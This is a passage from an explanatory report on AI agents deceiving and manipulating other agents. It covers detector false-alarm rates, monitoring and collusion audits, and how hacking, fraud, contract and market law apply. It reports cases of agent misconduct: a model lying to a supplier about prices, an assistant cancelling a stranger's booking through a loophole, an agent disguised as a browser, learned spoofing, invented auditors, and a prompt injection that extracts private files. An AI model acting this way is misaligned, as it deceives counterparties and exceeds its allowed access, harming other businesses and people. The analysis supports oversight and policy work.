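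Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 exchanges between agents are manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 90 manipulative exchanges and 495 honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

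Only 90 of the 585 alerts (about 15%) are correct. An agent that broke off every flagged exchange would lose 5.5 honest ones for each manipulative one it stopped. That might be sensible if a successful manipulation cost a great deal, but not if it cost a few cents.

In a laboratory test where half the exchanges were manipulative, 95% of the same detector's alerts would be correct, even with the same catch rate and false alarm rate. Developers therefore need to estimate how common manipulation is in actual use before they can say how likely an alert is to be correct. The 1% rate used here is only an illustration.

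Reducing false alarms usually matters more than catching a few more cases. For at least half of its alerts to be correct, the detector in the example could wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of honest exchanges. The chess detector flagged the strongest impostors on 34% of their turns and honest agents in honest teams on about 0.03% of theirs. At those rates, it would raise 34 correct alerts and about 3 false ones across the 10,000 exchanges, and miss 66 manipulative exchanges. The 0.03% comes from a single false flag in 3,184 chances, so the true rate could be several times higher.

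A second check on the flagged exchanges can also help. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, it confirms 81 of the 90 correct alerts and only about 25 of the 495 false ones, so about 77% of the remaining alerts are correct. A second check that uses the same model and makes the same mistakes adds nothing.

### What makes detection easier

Shared records can reveal patterns that no single agent would notice, such as the difference between 5 and 17 failures in 100 games. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends watching the agent that gives the others their tasks, because its record contains every request it sends. This works within one company, but rivals would need someone else to keep the records and link them to identities that agents can't easily change. Monitoring also has a drawback. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*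 (2026) describes a "multi-agent security tax", meaning that tighter controls reduce harm but make agents work together less well.

Extra opinions help only if they come from independent sources. Huang and colleagues compared groups of ten agents with pairs. Each group and pair had one attacker that kept repeating a false answer. In the groups, 39.3% of honest agents ended with the false answer, compared with 45.6% in the pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. The honest agents in a group all read the same conversation and ran on the same model, unlike Anthropic's scouts, which reported independently. An agent that looks up a disputed fact elsewhere, or checks a sales forecast against recorded sales, gets evidence that the conversation can't distort.

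Auditors can also examine who gains. *Colosseum* (2026) measures collusion partly by the colluding agents' regret, which is how far their result falls short of the best they could have achieved. If secret cooperation brings them closer to that best result, auditors can detect this even when the agents' messages look innocent. A skilled honest agent may also do unusually well, so a large gain justifies investigation but doesn't prove manipulation.

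Incentives can show where to look for manipulation before anything has gone wrong. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models in 13,590 scenarios. When two agents divided a resource according to how much each said it was worth to them, the penalty for exaggerating had the largest effect on how often they lied. In a sales task, product quality had the largest effect, which determined whether an honest seller could make the sale. An auditor could therefore start with the deals in which the agent would lose most by answering honestly.

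The same study gives a reason to test agents in the job they will do. Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how manipulative they were in each of five tasks. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 would mean the same order every time and 0 no relationship. For example, the model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least in sales.

Planned tests, in which the tester knows which exchanges are manipulative, can measure how many of those exchanges a detector catches and how many honest ones it wrongly flags. These tests need to be repeated as manipulators adapt. In the chess study, a detector based on pairs of words scored 0.99 out of 1 on early impostors but 0.02 on later ones, using a measure that counts both missed impostors and false accusations. The study's own detector was given 20 labelled examples of each new strategy, half from impostors and half from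 honest agents, and improved on 43 of 62 strategies. Labelling such examples requires knowing which agents are impostors, and planned tests are one of the few ways to find out.

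## Why manipulation is hard to classify as hacking

Proving that one agent misled another doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law. Hacking laws mainly protect computers against intruders, fraud laws protect people against liars, and market laws protect prices. In most of the manipulation described so far, an agent misleads a machine through access it legitimately has, so the act fits each kind of law only in part.

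### Open and closed gates

The main US hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest offence covers anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access they have. The leading interpretation is the US Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. He used his own valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work.

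The Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not violated the CFAA. It described the test as whether the gates are up or down, meaning that a person either can or can't enter a computer system, and the same applies to each area within it. An employee who is allowed to open a folder doesn't break this law by opening it for a bad purpose, but does break it by opening a folder that is off-limits. The Court noted that the government's broader reading would make a criminal of an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

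Sending a false offer to an inbox that accepts mail from anyone doesn't bypass any access restriction. Neither does placing a fake order on an exchange or posting a misleading comment on a public page. The CFAA has a separate offence for fraud, but that also requires unauthorised access, according to the statute's text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site.

The Court did not decide whether a gate has to be technological, such as a password, or can also be a term in a contract. According to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*, the law professor Orin Kerr had urged the technological view. The difference matters when software is badly protected. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant discovered that any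 user could cancel another user's reservation, and removed a stranger. If only technology counts, that gate was up. If the gym's terms count, it was probably down. (Australian law would govern the real case.)

Prompt injection can come closer to hacking than lying does. Suppose a seller hides text in a product listing that makes a buying agent open a file of its owner's private price limits, which the seller could not have opened directly, and email them to the seller. A prosecutor could argue that the seller used the agent as a tool to access a restricted file, while the defence would say that the agent had permission to open the file and the seller only published text. A seller who instead gets a better price by lying about a display error has not accessed any restricted information.

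### Damage without a break-in

The CFAA also bans knowingly transmitting a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. The sender doesn't have to enter the computer to commit this offence. The Ninth Circuit's *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction, lists the transmission and the intentional damage as separate elements that the government must prove.

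Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information, and *Van Buren* gives corrupted files as an example. The self-copying programs in Anthropic's turf war would probably meet that definition if a person had released them on purpose. An agent that accepts a bad deal is not damaged in this sense, because its software still works as before.

Data poisoning is harder to classify. A model that writes gibberish after a trigger phrase is arguably a program with impaired integrity. But the poisoner only published some text, and the developer's own crawler fetched it. Hacking also requires that the poisoner intended the damage, which would be easier to prove for a gibberish backdoor than for comments praising one aircraft maker over another.

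Other countries' laws may cover more. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts intended to impair a program or make data unreliable. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server normally consents to receiving emails, but not to emails sent to disrupt the system. A court could apply the same reasoning to text written to spoil a model, although a developer that collects text from the whole web has consented to receive much more than the owner of a mail server has.

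Germany's offence of computer sabotage includes "entering or transmitting data" while intending to cause damage to another, according to the translation published by the UN crime office UNODC. It applies if this interferes with data processing of substantial importance to the victim, and carries up to three years in prison. Deliberately poisoning training data without breaking into a system could therefore be a crime in Germany even if a US court found no damage.

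### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that the two companies agreed in 2024 to pause such shopping, and that Perplexity then resumed it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. If so, the agent misled Amazon's software about what kind of visitor it was.

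In March 2026 a district judge, Maxine Chesney, barred the agent from Amazon's systems while the case continued. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a ruling against a company that kept using Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the accounts' owners had given it permission.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on August 4. Its reasoning depended on how the agent works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the agent takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that it is the user who enters Amazon's computers, with the agent's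 help. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's description of the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

The alleged disguise did not change this result, because the court was deciding who had accessed the site, not what the visitor had pretended to be. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the court might treat an agent differently if it had more autonomy or if its maker's servers contacted the website directly. The court was only predicting who was likely to win. It left other legal claims open and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether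 Amazon could now sue the users instead.

The appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It also blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store, and both moves relied on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on November 20, the district judge indicated that at least one claim might be viable, which concerned the conduct of Perplexity's own employees (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1, the judge had cut part of the amended suit but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

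### Fraud when nobody believes the lie

A disguise or an invented quote looks more like fraud than hacking, but fraud law traditionally required that a person be deceived. In 1903 an English judge defined deceiving as inducing "a man to believe that a thing is true which is false". A machine such as a car-park barrier can't believe anything, so someone who cheated one might escape a charge of obtaining property by deception, although prosecutors could sometimes charge theft instead.

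The UK responded with the *Fraud Act 2006*, which replaced the old deception offences in January 2007. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause a loss. The representation must be untrue or misleading, and the person making it must know that it is or might be. The victim doesn't have to believe it. In an example from the Act's explanatory notes, someone who pays with a card they have no right to use commits the offence whether or not the shop is fooled.

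Section 2(5) extends this to statements submitted to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". The notes give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had thought the clause unnecessary, while accepting that it was unclear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine. Under the clause, a person who knowingly sends a false quote to a supplier's agent could commit fraud even if no human reads it.

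In 1986, Germany added an offence of computer fraud alongside its ordinary fraud offence, which requires that a person be mistaken. As translated in *German Computer Crime Law*, the new offence covers someone who seeks an unlawful gain and harms another's property by influencing the result of data processing, including through "the use of incorrect or incomplete data". The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention has a similar article on computer-related fraud.

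Neither law requires a court to decide who was deceived when the victim is an agent. The British offence depends on what the speaker knew, and the German one on what happened to the data processing and the victim's property. Where a law requires a deceived person, a court would probably look at the owner. The owner would believe something false if they had read the agent's report that a wholesaler normally charges $1, but would have no belief about the price if they had never looked.

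These repairs only cover cases where a machine is deceived, so they leave out lies told by a machine. When Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a simulated supplier about what it was paying for soda, no person had chosen the false figure. If it did this in a real business, an owner who hadn't read the emails wouldn't know about the lie, and a court couldn't convict the model because it isn't a person. US wire fraud law has the same gap, because prosecutors must prove an intent to defraud.

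Civil liability is easier to establish. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong statement about refunds because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the case involved a customer, and a company may not owe a rival the same duty of care.

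### Whose knowledge counts when programs contract

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide whose state of mind mattered when a program made the trades. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program whose programmer had set it to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, for 10 bitcoin each if the order book was empty or very thin. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make necessary changes to its systems, which led the exchange to close other customers' positions and buy ether for them at the best price available. They bought from B2C2 at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, although its terms said that completed orders were irreversible, and B2C2 sued and won.

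Quoine had argued that the trades rested on a mistake. A contract can be void if one party knows that the other is mistaken about one of its terms, but here no human on either side knew that the trades were happening. The court therefore asked whether, at any point from programming until the contracts were made, the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and was acting to exploit this. The majority found no such knowledge or purpose. It also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented.

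The court's approach depends on when a company knew that its agent was profiting from another agent's fault. Suppose a company's agent lists a $20 part for $5,000, and a faulty buying agent orders one on Monday. If the company planned to catch faulty agents, it had the relevant knowledge from the start. If it learned of the fault only on Monday night and left the listing up to profit from it, the court would count that knowledge for Tuesday's sales. An owner who never checks is better protected, although the court treats deliberately ignoring the obvious as actual knowledge.

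The ruling covers deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so a court can work backwards from an output to the programmer's reasons. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses the harder case of non-deterministic programs that run without human involvement. If a trading program learned a tactic from profit alone, its developer may have had no reason for that tactic and may not even have known about it.

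The same judgment distinguishes lying from silence, citing *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a farmer sold new oats to a racehorse trainer who thought they were old. A seller who fails to correct such a mistake commits no fraud. An agent could therefore often profit from what a rival's agent doesn't know, as long as it says nothing false and its owner has no separate duty to disclose.

### Spoofing that nobody chose

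The US ban on spoofing applies only if a trader intended to cancel an order before anyone filled it. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a futures trader, Michael Coscia, whose programmer had testified that Coscia asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". There is no such testimony when a program learns the strategy through training. The developer in Byrd's simulation had asked only for profit, and the program learned to place fake bids. If anything like an intention existed only in the training loop, a prosecutor has nobody to charge with spoofing.

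One solution is to punish recklessness. A US rule on commodities fraud already covers reckless as well as intentional use of a manipulative or deceptive device, and CME Group's 2026 notice bans reckless disregard for orderly trading. A firm that kept using its program after seeing it score highly on a spoofing detector would struggle to claim that the result was a surprise. If the firm had never tested the program, it could more plausibly plead ignorance, unless the rules required testing.

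The EU's Market Abuse Regulation relies more on the effects of an order. It prohibits orders that are likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader shows a legitimate reason and follows an accepted market practice. A regulator would not need to prove that anyone intended to cancel the orders. This makes the rule easier to apply to learned strategies, but it puts more pressure on honest traders, who also cancel most of their orders.

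In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress creates opportunities for profit, and act to make such stress more likely. It also warned that AI could contribute to manipulation without its human managers intending or knowing it. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents people who developed or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A claimant still has to prove intent where the underlying law requires it.

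### Rules for people, firms and customers

The EU's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort a person's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An agent that tricks another agent changes the behaviour of software rather than a person. The ban might still apply if the tricked agent passed the false information to its owner, who then made a harmful decision. But if a purchasing agent overpaid without consulting anyone, no person's decision would have been impaired.

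Unfair-competition law protects firms more directly. Germany's act against unfair competition prohibits deliberately obstructing a competitor, which could cover poisoning a rival's agent. In the US, the Lanham Act lets businesses sue over false advertising. Courts generally expect the false claim to reach buyers in the market, so a private lie to one rival's agent would probably not qualify.

The Sherman Act's ban on price-fixing applies only if there is an agreement. Emails in which agents settle on a minimum price would be strong evidence of one, although a court would still have to connect the agreement to the agents' owners. A company that holds its own price high to teach a rival's program to follow has made no agreement. The Federal Trade Commission challenges Project Nessie as an unfair method of competition, which doesn't require an agreement.

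Contract terms can be stricter than any of these laws. In a notice, Amazon told Muse users that access by an unauthorised agent broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed". A platform can ban false identities in the same way, and close accounts without going to court. But its terms bind only those who accept them. A company that publishes misleading pages on its own website has no agreement with the developers whose crawlers read them. A trader who loses money to another user's fake orders usually can't sue under that user's contract with the platform.

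The rules that govern conduct between AIs bind the people and companies that use agents, and protect other people and companies. The popular claim that no such rules exist is therefore wrong, although an agent has no legal rights of its own. There is also a gap where a law requires knowledge and neither owner knew what their agents were doing.

### Ruses and perfidy

The laws of war offer a possible way to draw a line, because they allow some deception and forbid the rest. Article 37 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy's trust in a legal protection, intending to betray it. Perfidy includes opening fire after raising a white flag, which is forbidden because soldiers who have seen it happen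 may shoot the next person who really wants to surrender.

By analogy, an adversary that lures KataGo into a fatal ring of stones is using a ruse, as is a negotiator that hides its highest acceptable price. The three invented auditors on Microsoft's platform are closer to perfidy, because they exploited a role that agents need to trust for audits to work. An opponent that posed as an auction's proctor did the same. If such tricks became common, agents would have to ignore genuine auditors and referees too.

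The comparison with war has limits. Companies that trade with one another owe each other more honesty than enemies in war, who owe very little. An invented quote would count as misinformation in war, and therefore as a ruse, but it can be fraud in business. Soldiers also know which signs carry protection, such as a white flag or a red cross, whereas agents have no agreed list of protected signs. Reasonable candidates would be messages from an owner, identity credentials, safety warnings and a referee's announcements. The order book could be another, because so many traders rely on it to judge demand.

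### Should victims simply build better agents?

Someone who sees this as fair competition can point out that the victim's owner chose to replace a person with a machine, saves money by doing so, and can best judge how much protection the machine needs. If the law compensated every owner whose agent believed an implausible story about a display error, careful developers would in effect subsidise careless ones. Simple defences can be very effective, as a basic profit check would have been in that bargaining game. Courts would also struggle to separate manipulation from skill, because a price cut, a bluff and an unusual opening move all influence what a rival expects. A ban broad enough to catch every harmful case would discourage ordinary competition.

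The opposing argument is that better defences don't solve the problem and that the harm spreads beyond the victim. KataGo remained beatable even after repeated training against such attacks. Fake orders make genuine ones less useful, even to agents that know about the fakes, and damage honest suppliers' credibility. Many victims never discover what happened, so they can't learn from it.

Courts have sometimes ruled against trickery that used only moves the other side allowed. The gambler Phil Ivey won about £7.7 million by persuading a dealer to turn certain cards, which let him recognise them by tiny differences on their backs. The dealer agreed to every request, and Ivey sincerely believed this was legitimate play, but the UK Supreme Court ruled in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017) that it was cheating.

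People who favour new duties could propose that owners be required to test agents for deceptive strategies before using them, keep records of what the agents do, and stop them once a problem appears. These duties would cost small companies money, and tests would miss some strategies. But where liability depends on what an owner knew, an owner can be safer not checking for deception, and a duty to check would remove that advantage.

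The two positions are easier to reconcile for some acts than for others. Exploiting one agent's poor play mostly hurts an owner who could have bought or built a better agent, so there is a good case for allowing it. New duties make most sense for false identities, fake orders and poisoned public data, because these also damage information that others depend on, and no single victim can repair that damage by hardening its own agent.

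The table compares the main acts under three layers of rules. It leaves out the agent's instructions, because an owner who asks only for profit has forbidden none of these acts. The entries on law are general, and laws vary by country.

| Act | Environment's software | Platform's terms | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing orders one intends to cancel | Accepts each order | Futures exchanges forbid it | Illegal, but US intent is hard to prove for a learned strategy |
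| Inventing a competing quote | Accepts the message | Vary | Can be fraud if a person knows; otherwise perhaps a civil claim |
| Posing as an agent's owner | Often accepts the name | Usually forbid it | Can be fraud if done dishonestly for gain |
| Bidding under several names | Accepts each account | Often forbid it | Can be fraud if the bidder presents them as independent |
| Hiding an instruction that extracts private files | Accepts the text | Usually forbid it | Arguably hacking |
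| Playing odd moves that beat a game program | Accepts legal moves | Usually allow it | Generally lawful |
| Holding a price to steer a rival's learning | Accepts the price | Usually allow it | Usually lawful without an agreement, though the Nessie case tests this |
| Planting comments to spoil a rival's model | Often accepts them | Often forbid it | Possibly criminal damage or sabotage if intended |
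| Giving suspected copiers false answers | The developer controls it | The developer writes them | Possible claims from paying customers |
| Disabling a rival's account on a shared server | Allows it if the agent has the access | Usually forbid it | Probably a computer crime if a person intends it |
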